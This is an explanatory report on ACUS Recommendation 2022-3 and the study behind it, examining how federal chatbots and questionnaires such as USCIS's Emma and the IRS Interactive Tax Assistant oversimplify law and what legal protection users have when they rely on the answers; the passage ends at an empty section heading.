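# ACUS Recommendation 2022-3: Automated Legal Guidance at Federal Agencies

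## What ACUS adopted and how the study behind it was done

Recommendation 2022-3, *Automated Legal Guidance at Federal Agencies*, is a list of twenty recommendations on how U.S. federal agencies should design, run and describe the chatbots, virtual assistants and online questionnaires they use to explain the law to the public. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), an independent federal agency that studies administrative procedure, adopted the list on June 16, 2022 and published it on July 5 in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. (ACUS's web page for the text is dated June 28.) Nineteen of the recommendations address agencies generally, and one addresses the General Services Administration (GSA), which helps other agencies buy and build technology. Agencies are not required to follow any of them.

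ACUS's *Automated Legal Guidance at Federal Agencies* (2022) opens with the examples of Emma, the U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) chatbot, and the Interactive Tax Assistant, a questionnaire on the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) website. ACUS names eleven agencies that had introduced or piloted such tools within three years. It based its advice on a study by two law professors it appointed as consultants, Joshua Blank of the University of California, Irvine, and Leigh Osofsky of the University of North Carolina. They delivered a report to ACUS in May 2022 and published a revised version as a law review article in 2023. All three documents cover the same subject, but ACUS approved only the recommendation, and the article goes further than ACUS did.

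### ACUS and its procedure

Congress created ACUS in 1964. According to the Federal Register notice (2022), ACUS studies the "efficiency, adequacy, and fairness" of agency procedures and makes recommendations to agencies, the President, Congress and the Judicial Conference, which sets policy for the federal courts. Its members are senior federal officials, academics and private-sector experts. All but the Chairman serve unpaid (ACUS, 2022).

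ACUS's voting body is the Assembly, which has 101 members. The papers for its *77th Plenary Session* (2022) include the ACUS bylaws and a list of everyone entitled to take part. Senior fellows, special counsel and liaison representatives of other bodies may speak in the Assembly but cannot vote or make motions. In June 2022, several agencies that run automated tools had a voting member, including the Department of Homeland Security (the parent of USCIS), the Department of Education and GSA. The list includes no member from the IRS. Under the bylaws, members act on their own views and need not represent their agencies.

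An ACUS project normally begins with a consultant's report. A standing committee, in this case the Committee on Administration and Management, then works through a draft recommendation in public meetings. The committee's text goes to the Assembly, along with any amendments from members or from the Council, a smaller body within ACUS. The Assembly debates the text and votes on it at a plenary session.

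| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| Fall 2021 | Interviews with agency officials |
| March 25, 2022 | Consultants' draft report |
| April 26 | First draft recommendation before the committee, twenty paragraphs |
| May 5 | Committee's proposed recommendation online |
| May 26 | Consultants' final report |
| June 3 | Committee's text for the Assembly, twenty-one paragraphs |
| June 13 | Marked-up text with proposed amendments |
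| June 16 | Adoption by the Assembly, twenty paragraphs |
| July 5 | Publication in the Federal Register |

### What changed between the first draft and the vote

The text became firmer in committee. In ACUS's April draft, agencies "should consider publishing" the questions and answers they had programmed into a tool. By June the committee had removed "consider", so agencies should publish them. The June text also has tools put users in contact with a human representative, instead of giving out contact information for one as in the April draft. The committee also added a provision on evaluation by outside researchers.

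The plenary papers record proposals but not votes, though comparing them with the adopted text shows which proposals succeeded. The most consequential came from the Council, which rewrote the explanation of why these tools carry a special risk. The committee had written that critics think the tools can "oversimplify or misstate the law", and that they raise unique concerns because they can appear to be human. The Council found this unclear. In its version, which the Assembly adopted, the risk is that people type in facts about themselves and then assume the answer accounts for all of those facts.

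That is a better account of the danger in a tool like the Interactive Tax Assistant, which nobody would mistake for a person. But the Council also dropped the plain statement that a tool can misstate the law, leaving only a warning in paragraph 2 about "potentially oversimplifying" it. The Council rewrote the rest of paragraph 2 in the same spirit, putting less emphasis on what the tools tell people and more on what people expect of them. The committee had listed guidance that looks more personalized than it is as a downside in its own right. The adopted paragraph instead lists the risk that people will not know whether, or in what cases, the agency means them to act on an answer.

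Two law professors tried to narrow the text. *Comment from Special Council Jeffrey Lubbers on Automated Legal Guidance* (2022) proposed adding "when feasible" to the paragraph on giving users a written record of their exchange. Lubbers, of American University, feared that the requirement would discourage agencies from using the tools at all, and pointed out that the consultants' report had no example of an agency that already provided such a record. The adopted paragraph does not include those words. Jack Beermann of Boston University thought one of the transparency paragraphs was "way in the weeds" and might expose contractors' proprietary information, but ACUS kept all seven of those paragraphs.

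The last paragraph of the recommendation covers agencies that reserve the right to depart from a tool's answer. The committee had limited it to departures in a later investigation or adjudication. Beermann suggested deleting that limit, and the adopted text does not include it. The adopted paragraph adds a clause, not in the June 13 markup, that an agency should also state its position in the user's written record. The recommendation went from twenty-one paragraphs to twenty because ACUS merged two overlapping paragraphs on fitting tools to the people who use them.

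### Guidance, and why agencies automate it

Formal law consists of statutes, regulations and court decisions, which bind both agencies and the public. Agencies issue guidance to explain or interpret that law, but guidance does not have the force of law. The tax code is formal law, for example, while an IRS web page summarizing part of it is guidance. The Congressional Research Service (2021) divides guidance into two categories from the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute that governs how agencies act. These are interpretive rules, which give an agency's reading of a statute or regulation, and general statements of policy, which give its position on an issue, such as its enforcement priorities. ACUS used a wider definition that also includes any other material agencies consider guidance, so a chatbot's reply need not fit either category for the recommendation to apply.

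Whether guidance is legally binding matters less in daily life than the definitions suggest, because most people have no lawyer to check an agency's summary against the statute. Blank and Osofsky argue in *Automated Agencies* (2023) that the agency's explanation is "practically binding" on these people, who follow it or give up a claim because of it.

Agencies have several reasons to automate this work. The Plain Writing Act of 2010 requires them to write to the public in a clear, concise and well-organized way, and officials told Blank and Osofsky that many people will not read complex requirements. Agencies also feel pressure to match private companies. When the Department of Education introduced Aidan, its student-aid assistant, Secretary Betsy DeVos wanted services "on par with world-class financial firms". Executive orders in 2019 and 2020 pushed agencies to use artificial intelligence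 generally. Agencies also want to give consistent answers. The IRS built the internal forerunner of its public tax tool in 2008 because its phone staff, working from printed publications, had been giving callers conflicting answers.

Staff shortages also make a tool that is available at all hours attractive. Blank and Osofsky cite a January 2022 NPR report that taxpayers had a 1 in 9 chance of getting a call to the IRS answered. The pressure has continued, and their later post, *Automating Federal Agencies*, discusses a Trump administration proposal to replace many agency workers with chatbots and similar systems.

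It is less certain whether the tools relieve staff. The officials interviewed in 2021 treated high user numbers as a sign of success, but some were troubled that other parts of their agency were not receiving fewer questions. This may be because chatbots mostly serve people who would never have called.

### How the study was done

Blank and Osofsky first reviewed the automated guidance of all federal agencies, which varied a good deal. AskUSDA, from the Department of Agriculture, is essentially a search box that returns articles, including one on whether a traveler may bring home South African dried meat. AskTSA, the airport security agency's service on Facebook and Twitter, resembles a chatbot, but agency staff write the replies. Aidan interprets questions that students type in their own words. Some tools mainly handle appointments and account balances, and others explain legal rules.

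The authors identified two main designs from the canvass, one that sorts a user's question by topic and one that leads the user through fixed questions to an answer. They then did detailed legal research on the most sophisticated example of each, Emma and the Interactive Tax Assistant. They imagined a person with a plausible problem, put that person's question to the tool, and compared the reply with the relevant statutes, regulations, rulings and cases. The Interactive Tax Assistant did well on simple questions, such as one about a filing deadline.

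The third part was a set of ten interviews in the fall of 2021, which ACUS helped to arrange. They were semi-structured, so the authors had topics to cover but could follow up on what they heard. The officials came from USCIS, the IRS, GSA and Federal Student Aid (the Department of Education office that runs Aidan). Some knew the technology, some knew how their agency writes guidance, and some knew both. The authors asked why the agency had built its tool, how it kept the content current, how it fitted the tool's answers to its other guidance, and how it judged whether the tool worked. *Redesigning Automated Legal Guidance* (2022), a summary of the study for a general audience in The Regulatory Review, lists the Government Accountability Office where the article lists GSA. This looks like a slip, since GSA helps other agencies build such tools.

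The design leaves some large gaps. The researchers interviewed no users. They explain that agencies already survey users about their experience, and that they wanted to examine how the law changes when it is turned into an answer, which such surveys miss. That is a fair reason, but it means the study has no direct evidence of how many people believed an answer, acted on it or came to harm. The researchers also tried to interview agencies without well-developed tools but could not secure any, so any agencies that had considered the technology and rejected it are missing.

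The study can't be used to compute an error rate, because the authors chose their test questions to illustrate kinds of problems. They describe the results as "merely that—examples". A wrong answer about a scholarship, which a reader can check against the tax ruling, shows that the tool could go wrong in that way, but not how common such answers were. The authors also claim more generally that deviations are inherent in the task, because a simple answer to a question of complicated law has to leave something out. This argument is persuasive, but the study did not test it.

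Blank and Osofsky report that no federal agency publishes an archive of changes to its tool's questions and answers, and that none seems to plan one. They canvassed agencies broadly, but could ask about future plans only at the few that agreed to talk. They have stronger evidence about the attitudes of the officials who ran the most developed tools. These officials evaluated their tools mainly for ease of use, and showed little concern that an answer might fit a user's situation badly or that people might rely on it. They also said that agency staff vetted every question and response in advance, and that no tool composed its own guidance. The study therefore covers prewritten answers, and its findings on accuracy apply to generated ones only by analogy.

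### From the 2020 article to the 2025 book

Blank and Osofsky began the research for a 2019 conference on tax law and artificial intelligence. In 2020 they published a critique of existing systems, "Automated Legal Guidance", in the Cornell Law Review. Several of the tax examples in their later writing come from that article. In 2021 they expanded the research under ACUS. This led to the report in May 2022 and the recommendation three weeks later.

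Blank and Osofsky based their 2023 article in the Minnesota Law Review on the report, but changed the description of the study, the analysis and the proposals. They state that the views in the article are "ours alone", and on reliance those views differ from ACUS's. They want agencies to stand by some of their tools' answers, while ACUS only wants agencies to consider protecting users from penalties. Their book *Automated Agencies*, which has the same main title as the article, followed in April 2025. Its chapter on the research gives the period of study as 2019 through 2023, so the book draws on work that the Assembly did not have when it voted.

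### The four parts of the recommendation

ACUS arranged the twenty paragraphs under four headings. Design and management (paragraphs 1–6) covers whether to offer a tool, the procedures for writing and reviewing its content, and the use of outside vendors. Accessibility (7–10) covers plain language, testing with users and access to a human representative. Transparency (11–17) is the longest part and covers topics including unsettled law, stored data, updates and the disclosure that the tool is not human. Reliance (18–20) covers the user's written record and what an agency should announce about whether it will stand by its tool's answers.

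## How the tools turn law into answers, and where the answers go wrong

Emma and the Interactive Tax Assistant (ITA) both display text that agency staff wrote and approved in advance. Emma follows the sorting model, in which the user types a question and software matches it to a topic. ITA follows the answer model, in which the user picks a topic and answers fixed questions until the tool gives a result. Either tool can mislead even when every sentence it displays is true, because the software may have matched the question to too narrow a topic or failed to collect a fact that the legal answer depends on.

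### From question to prewritten text

USCIS launched Emma in December 2015, when its call centers were receiving over a million calls a month, many for general information available on its website. Users can type questions in English or Spanish, in their own words. When Blank and Osofsky typed "Where is my visa?", Emma displayed a list of visa types. They selected the fiancé visa, and Emma gave a short explanation and opened the USCIS page about it, but did not check whether the user qualified. By 2020, USCIS said, Emma had responded to more than 35 million inquiries from 11 million users, though call volume had not fallen substantially.

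The IRS opened its Interactive Tax Assistant (ITA) to the public in 2010. A taxpayer chooses a topic, such as whether medical and dental expenses are deductible, and then selects responses from menus. Each response determines the next question. The last screen states a result, such as "not a deductible expense". In January 2021 ITA had 55 topics, most of which required more than a dozen responses. Lawrence Zelenak, a tax professor at Duke, writes in *The Brave New World of Automated Agency Guidance* that ITA is in substance a printed decision tree with a friendlier interface, and that such trees date from 1963. He was writing for a 2025 symposium on Blank and Osofsky's book, held by the blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation.

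Usage figures for ITA conflict. IRS officials told Blank and Osofsky that it had over 5 million visits in 2020, compared with about 2.5 million in a normal year. The National Taxpayer Advocate, who heads an independent office within the IRS, reported 2.7 million for fiscal year 2020. The different reporting periods probably don't explain the whole gap.

### Simplexity

Both tools are examples of what Blank and Osofsky call "simplexity," in which the government presents complex law as if it were simple, without pointing out the complexity or changing the law. Actually simplifying the law would require amending it. For example, a one-line answer about deducting medical expenses has to leave out some of the current conditions, but it could be complete if Congress replaced them with a flat allowance.

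The practice is older than chatbots. In a 2021 Jotwell review of Blank and Osofsky's earlier work, the administrative law scholar Kristin Hickman listed the forms they had found in printed IRS publications, which presented contested law as clear, added the agency's own interpretation, and failed to explain possible exceptions. Officials told Blank and Osofsky that text in a chat window has to be shorter still. In one agency's usability tests, people read an answer and then asked a question it had already covered. The agency concluded that people were not really reading the answers and shortened them. That was sensible given the tests, but it leaves even less room for exceptions.

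### Emma and the eight-month trip

Suppose a permanent resident of the United States has a sick relative abroad and expects to be away for eight months, but doesn't want to endanger her immigration status. Blank and Osofsky asked Emma, "Can permanent residents leave the United States for eight months?" Emma replied that travel of less than a year "usually does not affect your permanent resident status". It added that people who do not intend to make the United States their permanent home can lose that status, and it described the travel documents she would need.

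Emma's answer about permanent residence is sound, but it did not mention that the trip could set back a citizenship application. Many permanent residents hope to become citizens, and for that they generally need five years of continuous residence. Under the immigration regulations, an absence of between six months and a year breaks that continuity unless the applicant can show otherwise, even if she has kept her permanent resident status throughout.

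The six-month warning was on the USCIS website, but she would have had to look for it. Emma's reply included a link on physical presence requirements for naturalization. Clicking it brought up a long passage about a separate requirement, the number of months an applicant must have spent in the country. The passage didn't include the warning, but the web page that opened underneath did. The travel page that Emma had opened with its first reply also contained the warning, but inside a tab titled "What if my trip abroad will last longer than 1 year?", which someone planning to be away for eight months has no reason to open.

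An immigration lawyer would probably have asked about her plans, but Emma's software had only the wording of the question, which matched the topic of permanent residence.

The same text can also discourage people too much. Blank and Osofsky imagine a permanent resident with a weak immune system who has spent over a year of the pandemic in Canada. Emma's reply about trips under a year implies that the resident's status is in danger, and the accompanying page advises getting a reentry permit before leaving, which she can no longer do. Yet a U.S. Customs and Border Protection spokesman had told NPR that officers considered pandemic travel problems case by case. She might stay away when an officer would have let her in. This reply is harder to fault, since an agency can't promise everyone that an officer will be lenient.

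Some omissions matter little. Emma described fiancé visas as a way to speed up the immigration process. They speed up entry to the country, but the permanent visa still takes as long as before. The authors thought this description was unlikely to mislead anyone in a way that mattered.

### Three questions for the Interactive Tax Assistant

ITA works well when the law depends on a few plain facts. In the authors' first example, a single mother wants to know in early April 2020 when her tax return is due. After a few questions about residency and refund status, ITA correctly gives July 15, the postponed deadline the government had set because of the pandemic. If she had expected to be living abroad on April 15, ITA would have displayed more questions first.

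In the second example, ITA's answer would be wrong for any tax year after 2017. A car salesman wants to take a Master of Business Administration (MBA) so that he can become a manager at his dealership. He answers no to a question on whether the degree is necessary to meet the minimum educational requirements of his trade, responds to a few more questions, and gets the answer that the cost is deductible. But he is an employee, and section 67(g) of the tax code, added in 2017, suspended the deduction for most employees' unreimbursed work expenses from 2018. Congress made the suspension permanent in 2025. Blank and Osofsky do not mention this rule in the example or give the tax year they entered.

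The point holds for a self-employed person who sells cars on commission, because section 67(g) does not apply to the expenses of running one's own business. Treasury regulations deny a deduction for education that qualifies someone for a new trade or business, and it is often debatable whether an MBA does so. The Tax Court denied MBA deductions in *Schneider* (1983) and *Link* (1988) but allowed them in *Sherman* (1977) and *Allemeier* (2005). The same court decided all four cases on different facts, so the difficulty is mostly in applying the test to a particular career. A short series of yes-or-no questions is poorly suited to that, and an unqualified answer of "deductible" hides the risk that the IRS will disagree.

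In the third example, ITA's answer is unfavorable to the taxpayer. A student wins a university swimming scholarship, and her parents use ITA to find out whether it is taxable. One of ITA's questions is how much of the scholarship was payment for services she had to perform. The offer letter requires her to take part in swim meets and perhaps fundraising, so they select "All", and the result is that the scholarship is taxable. However, ITA had no question about whether the university would cancel the scholarship if she could not take part. In Revenue Ruling 77-263, a published statement of its position, the IRS treated athletic scholarships as tax-free if the university does not cancel them in that case.

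In this example, the scholarship letter includes fitness and health requirements, so the university might withdraw the scholarship after an injury, and then the ruling may not help her. But the parents of a swimmer who would keep the scholarship if injured could also select "All" and get the same result, which would conflict with the ruling, at least for tuition. They might never discover the conflict. An audit can expose a deduction that a taxpayer should not have claimed, but the IRS has little reason to question a family that reports too much income.

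Blank and Osofsky also object that ITA called artificial teeth deductible without qualification. This is their weakest example, because the limit they quote comes from a provision on cosmetic surgery and probably does not affect ordinary dentures.

### Why officials thought the content could not be wrong

The officials interviewed in 2021 had a narrower idea of error. One said that "none of the content itself could ever be inaccurate", because the agency published only approved content. In this view, a reply could be on the wrong topic but not false. In *The Automated Legal Guidance Effect*, Sarah Lawsky, a law professor at Illinois, describes the tools as chopping up existing guidance and serving the user the relevant pieces. Her description suggests why the officials were so confident, since officials who trust the guidance will also trust pieces of it.

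The eight-month trip shows the flaw in this reasoning. A sentence can be accurate on a page about permanent residence but mislead someone who asked, in general terms, whether she could leave the country. Vetting each passage on its own will not catch this problem, because it depends on whether the passage fits the person who receives it.

The "success rate" that USCIS reported for Emma in 2020, 93 percent in English and 90 percent in Spanish, has the same limitation. USCIS also pointed to a large fall in "I don't know" replies. Officials who ran sorting tools looked for questions that often drew such replies and added content to cover them. Counting those replies tracks how often the software finds something to display. Emma found something to display about the eight-month trip, so that exchange would not have counted as an "I don't know". Measuring legal accuracy would require people who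 know immigration law to compare replies with users' circumstances, which Emma did not collect.

User surveys can't fill this gap, since a traveler who has never heard of the six-month rule can't complain that it is missing. Lawsky suspects that simpler and more colloquial answers make users happier. If so, answers that leave out rules might even get higher ratings. A human backup helps only in some cases. Nepyork's *USCIS Encourages Use of Existing Live Chat Feature with Virtual Assistant Emma* (2024) describes a weekday service that connects users to staff when Emma has no answer. Emma had given the traveler an answer, so she would have had no obvious reason to look for a person.

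### Print and phone guidance go wrong too

People also leave out parts of the law when they explain it, and Blank and Osofsky accept that automated guidance is "not uniquely problematic". Their own MBA example omits section 67(g), even though they are specialists writing for other specialists. The fair comparison is with the other help available to a person without a lawyer. IRS booklets have room for more exceptions but can run to hundreds of pages. IRS phone staff can ask follow-up questions, but few callers reached them in 2021.

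Phone staff also make mistakes. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the IRS, listened to 200 recorded calls from February to May 2025 for *Taxpayers Continue to Experience Customer Service Issues When Calling Certain IRS Telephone Lines* (2026). Employees gave inaccurate information in 14 of them, in some cases because they had asked too few questions to understand the problem, which is close to what went wrong with the scholarship. Most of the calls were about accounts and notices, so their error rate cannot be compared with ITA's. Some older evidence favors automation, as the IRS found that its phone staff gave more accurate and consistent answers once they were using the internal version of ITA.

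In Lawsky's view, the automated tools differ from a booklet because they can appear to give personal advice. She compares the tools with ELIZA, a 1960s program that turned users' remarks into questions. Its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, found that people who knew it was a machine still insisted that it understood them. The comparison suits Emma and Aidan, which hold something like a conversation, better than it suits ITA, though ITA does address its result to "you".

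### The tools in 2025 and 2026

Zelenak was more troubled by how little ITA covers. On April 15, 2025, he searched it for the amount a business must pay an independent contractor before it has to report the payment on Form 1099. The search returned five results, none of them relevant. A Google search and the free version of ChatGPT both gave the correct figure, $600. One easy question is weak evidence that ChatGPT is reliable, but it does support his complaint about ITA's coverage.

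Blank and Osofsky, in *How Should the Government's Automated Legal Guidance Evolve?*, replied that agencies keep their tools limited because they lack the resources to explain complex law and fear getting it wrong. They warned against relying on generative AI instead, citing a 2025 article in the Journal of Empirical Legal Studies. The article found that leading AI legal research tools, including those that looked up documents before writing, invented material a substantial amount of the time. The general-purpose model in that study was GPT-4, which is several generations old by late 2026, so the error rates are a poor guide to current systems. Blank and Osofsky also cited a warning from Nina Olson, a former National Taxpayer Advocate, that automated systems can contain systematic errors even while taxpayers report being satisfied with them.

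None of the federal guidance tools the symposium covered generated its own text. Zelenak described Emma and Aidan as specialized search engines that used language processing to interpret a question and then retrieved possibly relevant documents. Aidan may soon matter more, since Blank and Osofsky give student-loan questions as an example of work chatbots could take over from staff. ITA was still a decision tree, and an IRS newsletter for the 2026 filing season similarly describes it as a question-based tool.

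The IRS has kept adding tools. Its *Congressional Update* (2025) announced a chatbot for general questions from international taxpayers. In April 2026 the agency launched Tax Debt Help, which has essentially the same design as ITA. It asks people about their finances and then points them to payment options, according to WICPA's *IRS launches tool to help taxpayers resolve tax debt* (2026).

TIGTA's *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026) is the most detailed test of a newer tool. It audits the chatbot that the IRS introduced in December 2021 for people who owe tax or have not filed. The chatbot has menus and a search box, and it gives preprogrammed responses without using generative AI. In March 2025 the auditors followed 206 paths through the menus and found 29 responses that the IRS could improve. Some led to broken links, and one offered a form without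 instructions.

The search box did much worse. For 44 of the 53 terms the auditors typed, the chatbot either failed to recognize the term or gave an insufficient response. "Debit Card" brought back the opening menu, and some terms produced programming code. The Spanish version had no search box. Most of these failures are obvious to the user, unlike the omission in Emma's reply. The audit gives no example of the chatbot misstating tax law, so it is better evidence about usability than about legal accuracy.

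TIGTA also found that the IRS had never assessed whether its collections chat tools were accurate or effective. IRS officials had credited the chatbot with reducing phone calls, but they had no analysis to support the claim. At the end of a session, the chatbot asked whether the information was helpful and told users that the IRS was collecting their responses to improve the service, but the IRS neither collected nor reviewed them. The IRS agreed with all nine of the auditors' recommendations and said it had repaired the broken links and insufficient responses.

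Zelenak expected agencies to avoid generative AI mainly for fear of ridicule, because the public would forgive a viral tax mistake from ChatGPT but not from the IRS. Events at the IRS suggest that stalled planning is also an obstacle. In March 2025, the IRS eliminated the office that was helping to write its long-term AI strategy, and officials told TIGTA that the strategy was on hold indefinitely while they waited for one from the Treasury. The IRS does use AI in other work. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, counted 126 active uses in June 2025, of which 65 were exempt from public reporting or too sensitive for it. Employees may use generative AI, but they must not enter sensitive taxpayer data or use it to make binding determinations, according to Valdez's *IRS Adopts Generative Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026).

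### How an invented answer differs from an oversimplified one

Emma's reply about the eight-month trip left out a real rule. A generative system composes new text for each reply, and it can make up a rule, such as that absences of up to nine months never affect citizenship, or cite a regulation that does not exist. Giving the system official documents to work from reduces this risk but does not remove it.

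A system that generates its own replies could also correct some of the faults described above. It might ask the traveler whether she hopes to become a citizen, or ask the swimmer's parents what happens to the scholarship if she is injured. Prewritten tools can ask such questions only if someone thought of them beforehand.

The two kinds of error also need different checks. Everyone who reaches a given passage of prewritten text sees the same words, so a lawyer can find the omission by reading the passage once, and the agency can correct it for all later users. An invented rule may appear in one conversation but not the next, even when the question is the same. To find it, the agency would have to test many wordings of each question before launch and keep checking real conversations afterwards.

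## What happens to a person who relies on an answer

If the IRS audits someone who followed a wrong answer from ITA, she still owes the tax the statute imposes. Her good faith matters much more in deciding whether she also owes a penalty.

### Why courts do not hold agencies to informal advice

Estoppel stops a party from going back on a statement that someone has reasonably relied on. Courts apply it between private parties but almost never against the federal government. In *Adler v. Commissioner* (1964), a federal appeals court held that taxpayers' reading of a government pamphlet could not estop the IRS. In *Miller v. Commissioner* (2000), the Tax Court wrote that an unclear or inaccurate IRS publication "does not help the taxpayer", because a publication cannot change the plain meaning of a statute. Blank and Osofsky cite both cases and apply the same rule to ITA.

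The Supreme Court gave a constitutional reason in *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990). Charles Richmond, a former Navy welder on a disability pension, asked a Navy personnel office how much he could earn without losing it. The staff gave him an outdated rule, and he lost six months of benefits after relying on it to take extra work. The Court rejected his claim because the Constitution allows payments from the Treasury only as Congress has authorized, and an employee's mistake cannot authorize one. The justices left open whether estoppel could ever succeed against the government. *Richmond* applies more directly to people claiming benefits than to people resisting a tax bill, but tax cases raise a similar concern that, if wrong advice bound the government, the staff who write a chatbot's answers could in effect amend a statute.

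An agency can still choose to stand by its guidance. The IRS requires its employees to follow the rulings it publishes in its weekly Internal Revenue Bulletin and tells taxpayers they may rely on them. The Congressional Research Service's *Reliance on Treasury Department and IRS Tax Guidance* (2025) separates tax guidance into regulations, guidance published in the Bulletin, and unpublished guidance. ITA's answers belong to the unpublished group. A taxpayer who is unsure about a planned transaction can also ask the IRS for a private letter ruling. Cauble (2015), a tax law professor, points out that a taxpayer is worse off getting a wrong answer by phone than through a more formal channel such as a private letter ruling.

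### A hypothetical tuition bill

Suppose a self-employed car seller takes a $30,000 MBA. He answers ITA's questions honestly, gets the result that the cost is deductible, and deducts it. The IRS audits him and successfully argues that the degree qualified him for a new trade. At an income-tax rate of 22 percent, the lost deduction costs him $6,600. The usual penalty for negligence or a substantial understatement is 20 percent of the unpaid tax, which adds $1,320. These figures leave out interest and self-employment tax.

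| Legal position | Tax | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present law, if no penalty defense succeeds | $6,600 | $1,320 | $7,920 |
| A penalty defense succeeds | $6,600 | $0 | $6,600 |
| ITA's answer binds the IRS | $0 | $0 | $0 |

If he would have taken the degree anyway, a penalty defense leaves him about where correct advice would have. Making the answer binding on the IRS would leave him $6,600 better off than a seller with the same degree who had never used ITA.

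His position is harder if he enrolled only because he expected the deduction. He cannot get the tuition back, so even with full relief from the penalty, he is worse off than if he had never asked. Cauble (2026) makes the same point in *Non-Experts’ Impressions of Informal Tax Guidance* about any step a taxpayer cannot easily undo.

### Defenses against the penalty

A taxpayer can defeat a negligence penalty by showing a "reasonable basis" for the position on the return. Treasury regulations give a closed list of authorities that can support this defense, which includes the tax code, regulations, court decisions and rulings in the Bulletin, but not ITA. Blank and Osofsky describe the defense as requiring the taxpayer to have relied on a listed source, which would rule out anyone who consulted only ITA. However, Tax Controversy 360, a tax law blog, explains that outside the Eighth Circuit the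 test has generally been objective. On that view, the defense is available if the listed authorities support the position, even if the taxpayer never consulted them.

The car seller might then have a defense he doesn't know about. The Tax Court allowed MBA deductions in *Sherman* and *Allemeier*, and those decisions are authority even if he has never heard of them. He would still need someone to find them and argue that his facts are close enough. A reasonable basis alone may also not be enough, because a shortfall of $6,600 can count as a "substantial understatement". To avoid the penalty for a substantial understatement, a taxpayer generally needs either stronger authority or a reasonable basis that he disclosed on the return.

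For most ITA users, "reasonable cause and good faith" is a more promising defense. It depends on all the circumstances, most importantly the taxpayer's effort to work out the correct tax. Expertise can count against a taxpayer. In *Sadberry v. Commissioner* (2004), the Tax Court rejected the defense of an attorney who said he had relied on the instructions to a tax form. It held that someone with his education should have sought professional advice instead of engaging in "guesswork". A car seller who answered all the ITA's questions carefully has a better case.

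The IRS's internal manual also allows staff to waive penalties for people who relied on wrong oral advice from the agency. Staff consider whether the person was prudent to rely on it, what documents the person can produce, and whether the IRS had provided the correct information elsewhere. Cauble worries that if "elsewhere" includes statutes and regulations, the last factor will count most against people who read only the informal version.

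The IRS has expanded penalty relief for people who rely on its written guidance, though the law still determines the tax they owe. Before October 2021, according to The Tax Adviser, relying on the frequently asked questions (FAQs) on the IRS website did not establish reasonable cause, though the Taxpayer Advocate Service thought that a posted FAQ might give some protection. The IRS then announced that anyone who reasonably relied on one of its FAQs in good faith would have a defense against negligence and other accuracy-related penalties. JD Supra's *IRS updates process for FAQs on new tax legislation* noted that the new procedures did not cover other information on the website. By July 2026, the IRS's *General overview of taxpayer reliance on guidance* also promised penalty relief for reliance on forms, instructions, publications and IRS.gov webpages.

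This could remove the $1,320 penalty in the hypothetical, but it is unclear whether the policy covers ITA. The tool is on IRS.gov, yet the policy does not mention it. The IRS says the informal guidance covered by the policy does not apply the law to "taxpayer-specific facts", while it advertises ITA's answers as "specific to your individual circumstances". It would be odd to protect someone who read a general webpage but not someone who answered a dozen questions on the same site. The IRS could settle the matter by stating whether the policy covers ITA.

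Section 6404(f) of the tax code gives firmer protection, but only for written advice. The IRS must cancel a penalty caused by its employee's wrong written advice if the taxpayer asked for the advice in writing, supplied accurate information and reasonably relied on the reply. Although an ITA session somewhat resembles such an exchange, ITA displays a disclaimer that its answers are not "written advice" under section 6404(f). The disclaimer would mean very little to someone who has never heard of that section. When Blank and Osofsky studied the tool, the disclaimer also did not cover the other penalty defenses or whether an answer bound the IRS.

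### When the answer is too strict

If the swimmer's parents in the scholarship example reported income that was not taxable, they need a refund, and penalty defenses would not help them. Cauble writes that taxpayers who discover such a mistake after the deadline for amending a return probably cannot get more time by showing that IRS guidance misled them. Binding the IRS to its answer would not help the parents either, because that answer led them to overpay.

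The permanent resident planning an eight-month trip has a similar problem. Holding USCIS to Emma's reply would not help her, because the reply was correct about permanent residence. She may no longer meet a condition for citizenship, and relief from penalties does not change that.

### What officials and users believed

Some of the officials Blank and Osofsky interviewed thought that users did not really rely on the tools. They thought that a tool offered general information, and that a person relied on the agency only after taking a further step, such as filling out a form. All the officials agreed that users could not rely on the tools in the legal sense, even when the answers were more personal. But one official said that the tool had no general disclaimer telling users that its answers were not binding. Aidan had no disclaimer about its advice either.

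The distinction between using information and relying on it is hard to defend. People fill out forms based on what they have read, and the traveler relies on Emma when she boards the plane. The IRS also encouraged people to use ITA for tax law questions, saying in a December 2021 tweet that the tool "has answers". By Cauble's figures, people used it 1.3 million times in 2023 up to May 6.

Cauble's survey of 2,191 U.S. adults provides some of the evidence about users that the interviews could not. She gave each respondent one of four tax situations, with guidance in the form of an IRS publication, ITA screenshots or an invented phone conversation. In the two situations where the guidance could lead a taxpayer to pay too little, 41 and 48 percent of respondents expected the taxpayer to face no penalty. In the two where it could lead a taxpayer to pay too much, 56 and 52 percent expected the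 taxpayer to get extra time to amend the return.

The belief about extra time is more clearly mistaken. People who expected no penalty may often be right, now that the IRS promises relief for good-faith reliance on its webpages. Cauble also found that people who saw ITA's screens were no more confident in their reading than people who saw a publication. This is some evidence against ACUS's view that people are more likely to rely on a tool that collects personal facts. The evidence isn't strong, because the respondents were judging an imaginary person's taxes and had nothing at stake themselves.

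### Unequal access to the law

Blank and Osofsky argue that these rules favor people who can afford advice. A client with a lawyer can rely on statutes, regulations and court decisions, which bind the agency. She can also pay for a written legal opinion that protects her from some penalties even if her position fails. Where the law is unsettled, her lawyer can disregard an agency's strict reading. A person without a lawyer will probably follow the tool. If its answer is too strict, she loses a benefit and may never find out. If the answer is too generous, the agency may challenge her position, and she has weaker defenses.

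The risk of an audit also varies by race. Cauble cites a study estimating that the IRS audits Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers.

Blank and Osofsky's account of the legal rules is well supported, but there is less evidence about who uses the tools. In a 2017 IRS survey that Cauble cites, slightly over 60 percent of taxpayers with incomes above $50,000 said they were very likely to use the IRS website, compared with slightly over 40 percent of those with incomes below $20,000. The lower-income group was more likely to phone. Officials told Blank and Osofsky that their agencies did not collect information on users' personal characteristics. The reasonable-cause defense also narrows the gap a little, because a court will expect more from an attorney than from a car seller.

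### The authors' proposals and ACUS's three paragraphs

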